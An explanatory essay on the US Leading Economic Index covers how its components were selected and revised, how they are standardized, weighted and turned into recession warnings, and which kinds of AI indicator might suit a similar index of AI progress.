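Their second tool was a Markov switching model, in which a series moves between a high-growth and a low-growth state. The period contained 34 quarters of recession, so the researchers treated the 34 quarters in which each series was most likely to be in the low-growth state as its signals. A series gained a point for a signal shortly before a recession or in most of the recession's quarters, and lost a point for a signal in a recession's last quarter or during an expansion.

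The results for the whole index were mixed.

| Test | Old index | New index |
|---|---|---|
| Probit score, one to two quarters ahead (lower is better) | 0.151 | 0.142 |
| Probit score, two to three quarters ahead (lower is better) | 0.177 | 0.182 |
| Markov switching score (higher is better) | 21 | 19 |
| Signals far from any recession | 3 | 0 |

The new index avoided the old one's false signals but was more likely to keep signaling a recession in the recession's final quarter. It turned down 21 months before the peak of December 2007, compared with five months for the old index. Levanon and colleagues thought the longer lead fitted how the economy behaved in those years. But a company that cut its spending when the index first turned down would have done so nearly two years before the recession.

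The strongest evidence for the revision came from a forecasting exercise. The researchers rebuilt both indexes for each month from January 1996 to July 2011, leaving out figures that would not yet have been published, and used them to forecast growth in the CEI. The new index reduced the average squared error by between 10% and 47%, depending on the horizon and the measure of growth. Replacing M2 with the Leading Credit Index reduced the error by 7% to 23% on its own.

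They also tested the other changes separately. The new measure of consumer expectations reduced the error for monthly growth in the CEI by 6% to 14%, and ISM new orders reduced it by 4% to 8%. Removing aircraft from capital goods orders made almost no difference. Aircraft were excluded because an airline may order planes up to five years before production starts, so a large order is of little use for predicting factory output in the coming months.

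Leaving out unpublished figures kept future data out of the equations, but the researchers had already seen the recessions of 2001 and 2007 to 2009 when they chose the new components. For consumer expectations, they ranked 23 versions of the survey data by how well each had predicted recessions and adopted an average that came second. The Leading Credit Index's data start in 1990 and cover three recessions, and the researchers developed the index after a financial crisis in which credit was central.

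In one case the researchers put economic significance ahead of a better fit, as Moore and Shiskin had recommended. New orders minus inventories, both from the ISM survey, did better than new orders alone in the Markov test and at two to three quarters ahead, but the researchers rejected it because they found the theoretical reason for including it more doubtful.

### Better data or hindsight

Klein concluded that virtually all the revisions up to 1996 reflected better statistics. Monthly figures replaced quarterly ones, broad series replaced narrow ones, and inflation-adjusted figures replaced current-dollar ones. He thought very few series were dropped because their timing had deteriorated. If he was right, the many revisions do not mean that the indicators keep failing.

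By Zarnowitz's count, about three-quarters of the 47 places on the four lists from 1960 to 1989 went to something the previous list had already measured. Twenty went to series carried over unchanged, and 15 went to substitutes for an earlier series of the same kind. For example, housing starts replaced building contracts because the figures were less erratic and came out sooner, and permits then replaced starts because they were smoother.

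The 1950 selection relied on data that ended in 1938, yet Zarnowitz found that it would have performed reasonably well at the turning points from 1948 to 1975. Hindsight cannot explain this result, because the series were chosen without data from that period.

Klein's case is weaker for the activities that disappeared from the lists altogether. Business failures were dropped in 1966 because of poor timing and conformity since 1948. The ratio of prices to labor costs was dropped in 1975 after failing to lead at three troughs in a row. Performance was at least part of the reason for removing consumer credit in 1975, materials prices in 1996 and money in 2012. Klein counts the switch to inflation-adjusted orders as an improvement in the data, but Zarnowitz and Boschan justified even that change by its effect on cyclical performance.

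Klein called the structure that produces business cycles "remarkably stable". The 2012 revision, which came after he wrote, fits that view least well. In its announcement, The Conference Board attributed the changes to structural shifts in the US economy, and its chief economist dated the shifts affecting money to the 1980s.

Choosing components by past performance is risky because so many series are available. Suppose a series has no connection with the business cycle and is equally likely to lead or lag at any peak. The chance that it leads at eight peaks in a row is 1 in 256, so among 800 such series, about three would do so by luck. Requiring an economic reason for each choice removes some of these, but researchers can usually think of a reason why a series led in the past.

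Beckman, who had overseen many of the revisions, was more cautious than Klein. He acknowledged that the changes had improved the index's record by correcting its failures in earlier cycles, but he pointed out that nobody can foresee what will be unusual about the next cycle. His caution applies mainly when researchers drop one activity and add another because of how each behaved in the last recession. Replacing a late or narrow measure of housing with a better one is much safer.

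### Candidates for an AI index

We cannot yet test AI indicators for conformity and consistent timing, because there is no dated record of a target to compare them with. Those two tests carried 40% of the weight in Moore and Shiskin's scoring system, and the highest mark they gave any series for economic significance was 75 out of 100. An AI series that matched that mark and got full marks on the remaining criteria would score 55 overall, below the average for the economic series they examined. Its short history would lower the score further, since they gave only two points for every five years of data.

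The components of an AI index must meet two further criteria that mattered less to economists. The first is resistance to gaming. Manufacturers don't order machinery to improve the LEI, but AI developers have strong reasons to tune their models for well-known tests, because customers and investors look at the results. At least one component the economists used, LIBOR, had this problem. Banks set it by submitting estimates, and from 2012 regulators fined several of them for manipulating it.

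The other consideration is how long a benchmark will last before scores approach the maximum. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) says he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September, so an index that still included FrontierMath would now show almost no further progress in mathematics, even if models were still improving.

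Newer tests may not last any longer. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that the best models scored under 1% on its new reasoning test in March. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the test's verified results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November, which were 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. The best score therefore rose from under 1% to 100% in about eight months, roughly one typical lead time of the LEI. The gap between the two November results is also a problem of statistical adequacy, because an index's makers would have to decide which setup to count.

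The table applies all eight tests to five kinds of AI indicator. The entries are judgments, and those for timing are conjectures.

| Test | Benchmark scores | Length of tasks completed | Computing power | Developers' revenue | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Consistent timing | Perhaps before revenue | Perhaps before revenue | Perhaps first | Perhaps after capability | Perhaps last |
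| Economic significance | Moderate; often narrow skills | High; close to real work | High; needed to train and run models | High; what customers will pay for | High; direct evidence of harm |
| Statistical adequacy | Moderate; depends on the setup | Moderate; few long tasks | Moderate; outside estimates | Good in audited accounts, otherwise patchy | Poor; depends on who reports |
| Smoothness | Poor; jumps when models come out | Poor; jumps when models come out | Good | Moderate | Poor; few serious cases |
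| Prompt publication | Good; often within days | Moderate; long tasks take time to run | Poor; months late | Moderate; quarterly | Uneven; hours to months |
| Resistance to gaming | Poor if the questions are public | Moderate | Good; chips are expensive | Moderate | Poor; companies may not report |
| Time until saturation | Months to a few years | No upper limit, but testers run out of long tasks | No fixed limit | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |

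Computing power does well on several tests, though its figures are published late. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, published in October, Epoch AI (2026) used data only up to the middle of the year. It estimated that new capacity was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. The series can therefore show a slowdown even while the total keeps rising, as a leading component must.

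Revenue is harder to inflate than a test score, but it is not very smooth or prompt. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% over the previous quarter, down from about 144% the quarter before. The filing is dated November 2, in the second month after the quarter ended. Under Moore and Shiskin's rules, a quarterly series published in that month gets 25 points out of 100 for promptness.

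Incident reports may soon arrive faster. From January 2027, New York law will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under California law (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). But the new duty could distort the incident count, much as the Department of Labor's new priorities distorted the number of job placements.

Benchmark scores are the easiest of the five to collect and probably the least suited to a permanent place. The history of housing data suggests that the makers could instead use an ability, such as mathematical reasoning, as the component and treat each test as a temporary measure of it. They would have to publish the rule for replacing a test in advance, for example when the best model passes 90%, and run the old and new tests side by side for a time. Without such a rule, they would be choosing new tests every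 year or two after seeing how the models had scored on them. That would give them many more opportunities for hindsight than the makers of the LEI have had, since the LEI's components have been overhauled only twice since 1989.

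## Putting unlike series on one scale

The components of a leading index are measured in hours, people, dollars, percentages and survey scores. Converting them all to percentage changes solves only part of the problem, because some series are far more volatile than others. In August 2009, share prices rose by nearly 8% while the factory working week stayed at 39.8 hours (The Conference Board, 2009). In a plain average of percentage changes, share prices would outweigh the working week almost every month. An index's makers therefore need a rule for deciding what size of movement in one series equals a given movement in another.

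### The six steps

To calculate the LEI, The Conference Board starts with the monthly change in each component. For hours, claims, permits, share prices and the dollar value of orders, it uses a symmetric percentage change:

xₜ = 200 × (Xₜ − Xₜ₋₁) / (Xₜ + Xₜ₋₁)

X is the component's value and t is the month. This formula divides the change by the average of the earlier and later values, while an ordinary percentage divides it by the earlier value. If weekly jobless claims rise from 200,000 to 250,000 and then fall back to 200,000, the ordinary percentages are +25 and −20, which add up to +5 even though claims are back where they started. The symmetric percentages are +22.2 and −22.2. They also cannot exceed 200 in either direction, which limits the effect of an extreme month. The Conference Board then reverses the sign for claims.

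The second step makes the changes comparable. The Conference Board measures each component's volatility, v, as the standard deviation of its monthly changes over a long sample. The component's standardization factor is then

rᵢ = (1/vᵢ) / k

where k is the sum of 1/v over all ten components. Dividing by k makes the factors sum to one. In an index with only two components, with standard deviations of 1% and 4%, 1/v would be 1 and 0.25, k would be 1.25, and the factors would be 0.8 and 0.2. A typical monthly change in either component would then move the index by 0.8%.

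In the third step, The Conference Board multiplies each change by its factor and adds the results:

iₜ = Σ rᵢxᵢₜ

This sum is the index's growth for the month before the trend adjustment, which is the fourth step:

i′ₜ = iₜ + a

The constant a is the average monthly growth of the CEI minus the average monthly growth of the unadjusted LEI. Adding it gives the two indexes the same long-run trend, which makes them easier to compare.

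The fifth step chains the growth rates into a level, starting from 100 in January 1959:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁ × (200 + i′ₜ) / (200 − i′ₜ)

This reverses the symmetric percentage formula. Finally, The Conference Board multiplies the whole history by 100 and divides it by the 2016 average, which sets that average to 100 and leaves the growth rates the same.

### One month worked through

Suppose the average factory workweek falls from 41.0 to 40.8 hours, jobless claims rise by 5%, share prices fall by 5%, and the other seven components contribute nothing. The table uses the factors The Conference Board was applying in January 2026.

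| Item | Symmetric change | Factor | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory week | −0.489 | 0.2464 | −0.1205 |
| Jobless claims, sign reversed | −4.878 | 0.0142 | −0.0693 |
| Share prices | −5.128 | 0.0418 | −0.2144 |
| Trend adjustment | | | −0.0858 |
| Total | | | −0.49 |

The LEI falls by about 0.49%, which would take it from 99.3 to 99.3 × 199.51/200.49, or 98.8. A twelve-minute cut in the average factory week lowers the index about as much as a 3% fall in share prices or a 9% rise in unemployment claims.

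Rounding can exaggerate small movements. The Conference Board's *Updating the Composite Indexes* gives an example for one April in which the contributions add up to 0.09 and the trend adjustment is −0.0321. The resulting 0.06% increase raises the index from 105.2 to 105.26, which is published as 105.3, so readers see a rise of 0.1 points.

Some figures are not ready in time for the monthly release. For November 2021, The Conference Board (2021) estimated two of the series on manufacturers' orders by extrapolating from their past values. It replaces such estimates when the real data arrive, but between benchmark revisions it updates only the latest six months. It corrects older months at the benchmark revision, when it recalculates the factors and the whole history.

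### Why a factor does not measure importance

The factory week's factor in January 2026 was 17 times that of jobless claims. It would be natural to conclude that The Conference Board considers hours 17 times as informative, but the factors contain no such judgment. Multiplying any component's factor by its volatility gives the same number:

rᵢ × vᵢ = 1/k

The LEI is essentially an equally weighted average of components measured in their own standard deviations, so a typical monthly change in any component has the same effect on the index. Unemployment claims are multiplied by a smaller factor than weekly hours because their monthly changes are about 17 times as large.

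In August 2009 the money supply had the largest factor of the ten components, 0.3580, only because it normally changed very little from one month to the next. After inflation, it fell by just under 1% that month, which took 0.34 points off the index. A rise of nearly 8% in share prices added only 0.30. Yet the money supply was among the worst components in the tests behind the 2012 revision.

Scaling by volatility still makes sense because some series move much more than others. Moore (1961), in *An Amplitude Adjustment for the Leading Indicators*, tried an early version on eight leading series covering 1947 to 1957. He smoothed each series with a 15-month moving average, so that its remaining changes mostly reflected the business cycle. The average monthly change was then 0.21% for the factory workweek and 3.09% for the debts of failed businesses. Moore rescaled every series so that its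 average monthly change matched that of industrial production, 0.71%.

The resulting index was smoother than one made from unscaled data. Moore's explanation was that series with large cyclical swings also tend to have large irregular movements, which averaged 15.1% a month for business failures and 0.33% for the factory workweek. Scaling down the large swings therefore scaled down most of the irregular movements too.

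The rule works badly for a very smooth series that no longer carries information. If every new model scored 99% on an AI test, the scores would hardly vary, so the test's factor would grow each time the index's makers recalculated the factors on recent data.

### How the pandemic changed the factors

Factors also depend on which months are in the sample. The Conference Board calculated its 2021 factors from data ending in December 2019. The Conference Board (2022) extended the sample to December 2020, which added the huge rise in jobless claims at the start of the pandemic.

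| Component | Factor, data to December 2019 | Factor, data to December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| LEI: jobless claims | 0.0326 | 0.0140 |
| LEI: factory week | 0.2798 | 0.2373 |
| LEI: share prices | 0.0393 | 0.0419 |
| LEI: interest rate spread | 0.1109 | 0.1247 |
| CEI: payroll employment | 0.5302 | 0.3230 |
| CEI: personal income less transfers | 0.2052 | 0.3146 |

A 5% rise in claims lowered the LEI by 0.16% with the old factor and by 0.07% with the new one. The factors for share prices and the interest rate spread rose slightly because the ten factors must still sum to one. In the CEI, payroll employment's share of the total fell from more than half to less than a third.

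One month can have this much influence because a standard deviation depends on squared changes. The factors imply that the standard deviation of monthly changes in claims was about 4.9% before the pandemic. Suppose claims then rise tenfold in one month, a symmetric change of 164%. Adding that month to the 356 earlier ones raises the standard deviation to about 10%, which alone would roughly halve the factor.

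Until December 1996, the index's makers measured volatility by the average size of the changes. If ordinary changes follow a bell curve, the same extreme month would raise that average by only about 11%. Switching to standard deviations, which square the changes, therefore made the factors much more sensitive to a shock like the pandemic.

The Conference Board also applied the new factors to the LEI from May 1990 onward, so claims now contribute less than half as much to the index's record before the recessions of 2001 and 2007 to 2009. The events of 2020 did not make claims a worse sign of those earlier recessions. In the tests behind the 2012 revision, claims had been the best component for forecasting one to two quarters ahead. By January 2026 the factor for claims had risen only slightly, to 0.0142, because the extreme months were still in the sample.

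An index's makers could avoid this by capping extreme changes or leaving out a few months when they measure volatility. They would have to set the rule in advance so that hindsight doesn't influence it.

### Components that enter by level

Since July 2005, The Conference Board has multiplied the interest rate spread's factor by the spread itself instead of by its monthly change. When long-term yields are one percentage point below the federal funds rate, the spread is −1 and subtracts about 0.12% from the LEI each month. If the spread stays at −1 for a year, it subtracts more than 1.4% in total.

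The Conference Board adopted levels for the spread between long-term yields and short-term rates because they better reflected how the spread anticipates turning points. Long-term yields that stay below short-term rates are still a warning, even if the gap is no longer widening. If the index used changes in the spread instead, a fall to −1 would lower the index in that month, but the spread would contribute nothing while it stayed there.

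The same method can raise the index even when the spread is getting worse. In July 2009 the spread narrowed from 3.51 to 3.40 points, but it still added 0.34 points to the LEI because it was far above zero. In August it added another 0.34, more than half of that month's 0.6% increase. *The Conference Board Leading Economic Index for the US Rose* (Georgia CEO, 2026) reports that financial components, especially share prices and the spread, accounted for all of the 0.1% rise in May 2026. A positive spread would have added to the index that month even without widening.

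The 2012 revision extended the method to the ISM Index of New Orders and the Leading Credit Index. For the ISM index, The Conference Board subtracts the long-run average and divides by the standard deviation, so an average reading contributes nothing. With the 2022 factor of 0.1702, a reading one standard deviation below average lowers the LEI by 0.17% each month. Consumer expectations probably enter by level too, since their factor rose from 0.0282 in 2009 to well over 0.1 after the revision, close to the factor for ISM new orders.

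The factors equalize the components' typical effects over one month, but over the six months that forecasters usually examine, a component that enters by level can move the index much more than one that enters by its changes. A component that enters by its changes and typically moves the index by 0.17% a month has a typical six-month effect of 0.17 × √6, or about 0.42%, if the changes are independent, because some of the rises and falls cancel. A component that enters by level and stays one standard deviation below average for six months subtracts 0.17 × 6, or about 1%. This difference contributed to the long decline of 2022 to 2024.

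### A falling index with rising components

According to The Conference Board's first estimate, the LEI fell by 1.2% between May and November 2025, even though eight of its ten components rose. Two features of the calculation help explain this.

One is the trend adjustment of −0.0858 a month, which lowers the LEI by 0.51% over six months even if every component contributes zero.

The adjustment is negative because the unadjusted LEI has grown faster than the CEI since 1984. Before 1984, the CEI grew faster. In the 2021 factors, the adjustment was −0.0760 for the period since 1984 and +0.0928 for 1959 to 1983. A single adjustment for the whole period would have been about −0.007, and in 2009, when The Conference Board still used one, it was −0.0101. The size of the current negative adjustment is therefore largely due to The Conference Board's 2012 decision to adjust the two periods separately.

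The components have to account for the remaining 0.7%. Part of it may have come from the two that fell, if they fell sharply. Level-based components can also subtract from the LEI while they are improving. Take a hypothetical case in which ISM new orders climbed steadily from one standard deviation below average to half a standard deviation below. They would count as a rising component, but their average reading would be 0.75 standard deviations below normal, so over six months they would subtract 0.75 × 0.17 × 6, or about 0.77%. Together with the trend adjustment, that is more than the whole fall in the index, so the other components could have made small gains.

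With the trend adjustment added back, the components' combined decline was 0.7%, much less alarming than the published 1.2%. Any warning rule based on the size of a decline has to account for this adjustment.

The published figure has also changed since then. In its June release, the Conference Board (2026) warned that the revised indexes were not directly comparable with those issued before that year's benchmark revision. Georgia CEO reports a fall of 1.3% from May to November 2025 in the revised data.

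### Other ways to set the weights

The Conference Board does not use the dates of past recessions to set its factors. Other composites use more information, and some require past data on the target.

| Method | What determines a series' weight | Needs a record of the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights after scaling | Its volatility | No |
| Common factor | How closely it moves with the other series | No |
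| Regression | How much it helped to predict the target in the past | Yes |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | How often its past signals were right and wrong | Yes |

The OECD removes the trend from each series, smooths the result, subtracts its average and divides by its average absolute deviation. It then averages the series with equal weights. Because this measure of volatility does not square the deviations, one extreme month affects it less than it affects the LEI's factors.

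The economists James Stock and Mark Watson proposed the common-factor method for business cycle indexes in 1989. They assumed that each series reflects one hidden state of the economy:

Δxᵢₜ = μᵢ + γᵢΔcₜ + uᵢₜ

Here Δx is the growth of a series, μ is its average growth, Δc is the change in the hidden state, γ measures how strongly the series responds to that change, and u is the series' own error. A computer estimates the hidden state that best explains why the series move together. A series with a strong response and a small error gets a large weight.

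Stock and Watson's coincident index was very similar to the CEI, despite its more elaborate statistics. Their leading index, which forecast the hidden state six months ahead, missed the recession of 1990. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago uses a related technique, principal components, to combine 85 monthly series into its National Activity Index. This technique finds the weights that make a single weighted average account for as much of the variation in all the series as possible.

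Weighting series by the first principal component can give too much weight to duplicates. Suppose an index combines two measures of factory orders, which have a correlation of 0.8, with a measure of credit that has a correlation of 0.2 with each. The first principal component gives each orders measure about 41% of the weight and credit 18%. Credit loses almost half of the one-third it would get under equal weights, because the index happens to include orders twice. Equal weights have a milder version of the same problem, since the two orders measures still get two-thirds of the total.

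Regression ignores how the series relate to one another except where this affects the forecast. The makers choose a target y and a horizon h and find the weights b that minimize the squared errors in

yₜ₊ₕ = a + Σ bᵢxᵢₜ + eₜ₊ₕ

This is the only one of the four methods that directly uses the size of the target's movements. It can also give a component a negative weight, as it did to consumer goods orders in Auerbach's equation for industrial production. Such an index is hard to explain to users because an improvement in orders would lower it.

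In the late 1990s the economist Graciela Kaminsky built an index to warn of currency crises. An indicator gives a signal when it crosses a threshold. Its noise-to-signal ratio, ω, is the share of calm months in which it gave a signal, divided by the share of months shortly before a crisis in which it did. The index adds up the current signals, each weighted by 1/ω. An indicator that gave signals in 40% of the months shortly before crises and 8% of calm months has a ratio of 0.2 and a weight of 5. If the shares were 30% and 24%, the ratio would be 0.8 and the weight 1.25.

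Kaminsky weighted each indicator by the inverse of its noise-to-signal ratio, using data on 76 currency crises in 20 countries. The United States has had only nine recessions since 1960, so ratios calculated from them would depend heavily on luck. An indicator that happened to give no false signals would have a ratio of zero and therefore an infinite weight.

Moore's figures from 1947 to 1957 suggest how such weighting might have affected a leading index. He did not count true and false signals, but he published the size of each series' irregular movements relative to its cyclical ones. This ratio was 1.10 for basic materials prices, 1.23 for share prices, 1.57 for the factory week and 4.89 for business failures. If the irregular movements are independent, the weights that minimize the noise are inversely proportional to the square of this ratio. Materials prices would get 35%, share prices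 28%, the factory week 17% and business failures 2%.

On those data, the weighted index would have had about 40% less noise than one with equal weights. But more than a third of it would have depended on materials prices, which later became too erratic to keep in the LEI.

### Simple weights against fitted ones

Moore compared an equally weighted index with one in which he weighted each series by its record, its economic link to production and the quality of its data. In the second index, he gave the factory workweek 20%, durable goods orders 17.5%, and business failures, new incorporations and materials prices 7.5% each. The two indexes were nearly the same. Moore thought this was partly because his largest weight was less than three times his smallest.

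A short calculation supports him. Suppose n series, all on the same scale, have a correlation of ρ with one another. The correlation between their simple average and an average with weights w that sum to one is

√[(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) / (ρ + (1 − ρ)Σw²)]

Σw² is 0.141 for Moore's weights and would be 0.125 for eight equal weights. The equally weighted average and Moore's have a correlation of 0.99 if ρ is 0.3, and 0.94 even if the series are uncorrelated. It is therefore seldom worth arguing at length over whether a component should get 10% or 15%. Weights matter when they are very unequal or when some are negative, and regression can easily produce both.

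In Auerbach's test, the index with fitted weights made forecast errors on new data that were about 8% larger than the official index's.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes found a similar pattern outside economics. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he compared equal weights with regression weights that researchers had estimated on one group of people and tested on another. The table shows the correlations between the predictions and the outcomes.

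| What the researchers predicted | Equal weights | Regression weights |
|---|---|---|
| Grades of graduate students in Illinois | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students in Oregon | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Whether psychiatric patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.34 | 0.46 |

Regression clearly did better than equal weights in the psychiatric study, which had 861 patients and 11 test scores, compared with only 90 students and 10 predictors in the Illinois study. Dawes argued that people are good at choosing relevant variables and knowing whether each should raise or lower the prediction, but much worse at combining them. With equal weights, people choose the variables and their directions, and nothing else has to be estimated.

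Economists have faced the same problem when combining whole forecasts. A simple average often does as well as, or better than, one that gives more weight to the models with smaller errors, although in theory the weighting should help. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, after studying forecasts of output growth in seven countries.

Errors in estimating the weights explain much of the puzzle. Suppose two forecasts have independent errors with standard deviations of 1 and 1.2. The variance of the error in their simple average is (1 + 1.44)/4, or 0.610. The best possible weights, 59% and 41%, reduce it to 0.590, which is about 3% lower. But the forecaster has to estimate those weights from past errors, and estimating one weight from T observations typically raises the variance by a fraction of about 1/T. With 20 observations the increase is about 5%, so the simple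 average is more accurate. The estimated weights do better only with more than about 30 observations.

Estimating more weights adds more variance. An AI index would have 20 observations after five years of quarterly data, and estimating ten weights from them would raise the variance by half or more. A forecaster with several hundred months of data can reasonably estimate ten weights, provided that the relationships stay the same, which they did not in Auerbach's data.

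Equal weights also fail when the components differ greatly in quality. If the two forecasts had standard deviations of 1 and 3, the simple average would have a variance of 2.5, compared with 1.0 for the better forecast alone. The best weights would be 90% and 10%, giving a variance of 0.9. Even rough estimates of these weights would beat the simple average, and so would dropping the poor forecast. An index with equal weights therefore depends heavily on how carefully its makers screened the components.

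## Turning the index into a warning

A leading index falls in many months when no recession is near. Economists who took every one- or two-month decline in the LEI seriously would forecast a recession several times a year, according to The Conference Board's handbook. Users therefore need a warning rule, set in advance, for what the index must do before they should expect a recession.

### Three falls in a row

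Journalists often report that three consecutive monthly declines signal a recession. The handbook lists the 13 runs of three or more declines that occurred outside recessions from January 1959 to December 2000. The table groups them by how long before the next business cycle peak they began.

| Start of the run | Three or more declines | Four or more declines |
|---|---|---|
| In the month of the peak | 2 (1973, 1990) | 2 (1973, 1990) |
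| 1 to 3 months before | 4 (1960, 1969, 1979, 1981) | 1 (1969) |
| 4 to 12 months before | 3 (1959, 1969, 1973) | 2 (1959, 1973) |
| More than 12 months before | 4 (1966, 1978, 1987, 1995) | 2 (1966, 1995) |
| Total | 13 | 7 |

The Conference Board treats the four runs that began more than a year before a peak as false signals. Requiring a fourth decline removes two of them, but it also removes every warning of the recessions that began in 1980 and 1981.

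These dates make the three-month rule look better than it was. They mark the first decline in each run, when nobody could know that two more would follow, and before 2001 the figures came out about five weeks after the month ended. The run that began in October 1979 was complete in December, but users would not have seen the December figure until early February 1980, after the January peak. The runs that began one to three months before the other peaks would also have come too late. Only the three runs with longer leads could have warned anyone before a recession started, and the rule also gave four false signals.

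The count also depends on the time limit. The handbook calls the run that began in November 1978 false because it started 14 months before a peak. In *How Reliable Are Recession Prediction Models?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, Filardo credits the three-month rule with a warning 13 months before the recession that followed that peak. The recession began in February 1980, so this warning, Filardo's earliest success, came in January 1979, the third month of the run the handbook calls false.

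Filardo compared four versions of the rule on the six recessions from 1960 to 1990, using revised data. Two of the versions also required each decline to exceed a minimum size.

| Rule | Average lead in months | False signals |
|---|---|---|
| Two declines | 10 | 9 |
| Two declines of a minimum size | 7 | 4 |
| Three declines | 7 | 4 |
| Three declines of a minimum size | 4 | 2 |

Stricter rules gave fewer false signals but less advance warning. Lead times also varied widely around the averages. The plain three-month rule's signals came anywhere from 13 months before the 1980 recession to one month after the start of the 1990 recession.

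### Duration, depth and diffusion

In its *Global Business Cycle Indicators Project*, The Conference Board does not endorse the three-month rule, which it calls simple and inflexible. It prefers the 3Ds rule, named after the duration, depth and diffusion of a decline.

The calculation starts with the change in the LEI over six months, which covers both duration and depth. Users convert it to an annual rate:

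g = (Iₜ / Iₜ₋₆)² − 1

I is the level of the index and t is the latest month. The rule also uses the diffusion index over the same six months. The Conference Board's *How to Compute Diffusion Indexes* counts a component as 1 if it rose by more than 0.05%, as 0 if it fell by more than 0.05%, and as 0.5 if it changed by less. Jobless claims count in reverse. The diffusion index is the average of these values multiplied by 100. The rule signals a recession when g is below a set threshold and the diffusion index is 50 or lower.

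The Conference Board's *Conference Board Leading Economic Index (LEI) for the US Declines in August* (2025) provides an example. The LEI fell by 2.8% in six months, so g was 0.972² − 1, or −5.5%, and the threshold was −4.1%. Only share prices and the Leading Credit Index supported the LEI over the period. The diffusion index was 25, which implies that one other component was roughly unchanged and the remaining seven worsened. Both conditions were met, so the rule signaled a recession.

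According to a note under the chart, such a signal means a recession is "likely imminent or underway". In the same release, The Conference Board said it was not forecasting one. It had made a similar exception for the May figures. Output was still growing a year later, according to Econbrowser's figures. The Conference Board's judgment was better than its rule this time, but users who must weigh a signal against its publisher's opinion no longer have a simple rule.

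In the handbook's test, with a threshold of −3.5%, the 3Ds rule led the six recessions from 1960 to 1990 by an average of 5.5 months (8, 5, 12, 7, 0 and 1), but the last two signals would have reached users after the recession had begun. The rule gave one clear false signal, in 1966, and The Conference Board considers the 1989 and 1995 signals borderline. A recession began in the summer of 1990, so the 1989 signal could count as an early success under a generous time limit.

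This rule has a better record than the three-month rule. The Conference Board had already seen all six recessions when it published this rule, but it wrote that it had deliberately not tuned the rule for the best results and that slightly different versions did about as well. If so, the good record did not depend on the exact threshold.

The Conference Board's instructions assign the diffusion index for June to December 1997 to September, the fourth month of the span. Nobody could have calculated that figure before the December data came out, so a researcher who measures lead times from the assigned months overstates every lead by three months.

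### A moving threshold

The threshold for the 3Ds rule has changed repeatedly. The last column of the table converts each annual rate into the actual fall over six months.

| Date | Threshold, annual rate | Fall over six months |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | −3.5% | 1.8% |
| 2006 | −4.5% to −5.0% | About 2.5% |
| August 2022 | −4.0% | 2.0% |
| January 2024 | −4.4% | 2.2% |
| May 2025 | −4.1% | 2.1% |
| 2026 | −4.3% | 2.2% |

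These changes could be recalibration, which keeps the rule equally strict when the index itself changes, or the publisher could be adjusting the rule to suit events it has already seen.

There is good evidence of recalibration. The Conference Board's *LEI signals US on cusp of recession* (2022) and *LEI for the U.S. Inched Down in December* (2024) both describe the threshold as a median, though neither specifies the median of what. A median of past declines would change whenever a benchmark revision changed the index's history. The Conference Board's *LEI for the United Kingdom Declined in October* reports a separate median of −3.5% for the British index, which suggests that a formula produces these numbers.

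The trend adjustment matters too. It lowers the LEI by about 0.9 points a year more than it did in 2009, which would justify lowering the threshold by a similar amount, and the threshold is 0.8 points lower than in 2001. But the adjustment cannot explain the threshold's whole history, because the threshold was already −4.5% or lower in 2006, before the separate trend adjustments of 2012.

Yearly benchmark revisions cannot explain all the recent changes in the threshold either. It was −4.3% in The Conference Board's *Leading Economic Index (LEI) for the US Declined in January* (2025), −4.2% in its *Leading Economic Index February 2025* (2025) and −4.1% in its *Leading Economic Index (LEI) for the US Inched Down in May* (2025). One benchmark revision could account for only one of these two changes. Perhaps The Conference Board adds each new month to the median as the data arrive.

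The diffusion index requirement, the other half of the rule, changed at the same time, from below 50 in the January release to at or below 50 in the February release. The rule can now give a signal when five components are rising and five are falling.

*The US Leading Economic Index Takes One For The Team*, a post on the investment blog The Capital Spectator, quotes the strategist Ed Yardeni's harsher accusation that The Conference Board had "tweaked the rule of thumb" rather than admit that the LEI had misled people. If he meant that The Conference Board had abandoned the three-month rule, he was wrong about the timing, because the 3Ds rule was in the handbook in 2001 and The Conference Board was using it in August 2022.

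The changes since 2022 are small and look mostly like recalibration. They move the required six-month fall by about 0.2 percentage points, less than the revision to the LEI's June 2026 level within two months. The fall of 2.8% in August 2025 would have produced a signal under every threshold in the table. Still, a chart that applies today's threshold to past decades may show signals that nobody received at the time. The Conference Board could avoid this problem by publishing the formula and keeping a list of its signals as first issued.

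### Estimating a probability

The 3Ds rule gives the same signal whether the LEI is falling at 5% a year or 15%, and none if it is falling at 4%. A probability model also measures how strong the warning is.

The economist Salih Neftçi proposed a model that updates the probability of a downturn every month. Filardo (2004), in *The 2001 US recession*, gives the formula:

Pₜ = qFᵣ / [qFᵣ + (1 − q)Fₑ], where q = Pₜ₋₁ + π(1 − Pₜ₋₁)

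P is the probability that a turning point has already occurred in the index. π is the chance that an expansion ends in any given month, which Filardo sets at 2%. Fᵣ and Fₑ measure how likely the latest figure would be in a recession and in an expansion.

Suppose P starts at zero and each new figure is four times as likely in a recession as in an expansion. P rises to 8% after the first month, then to 29%, 64%, 88% and 97% over the next four. Filardo's version gives a signal when P exceeds 95%, which happens here in the fifth month. If the fourth figure had been equally likely in either state, P would have stayed at about 65%. Under the three-month rule, by contrast, one small rise in the index restarts the count.

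Filardo smooths the LEI with a three-month average before applying the formula, so successive figures share some of their data. The model treats them as separate evidence, which probably makes P rise too quickly.

Markov switching models, which The Conference Board used in its 2012 revision, work on a similar principle. They also estimate from the data how the index behaves in each state and how often the economy switches between them.

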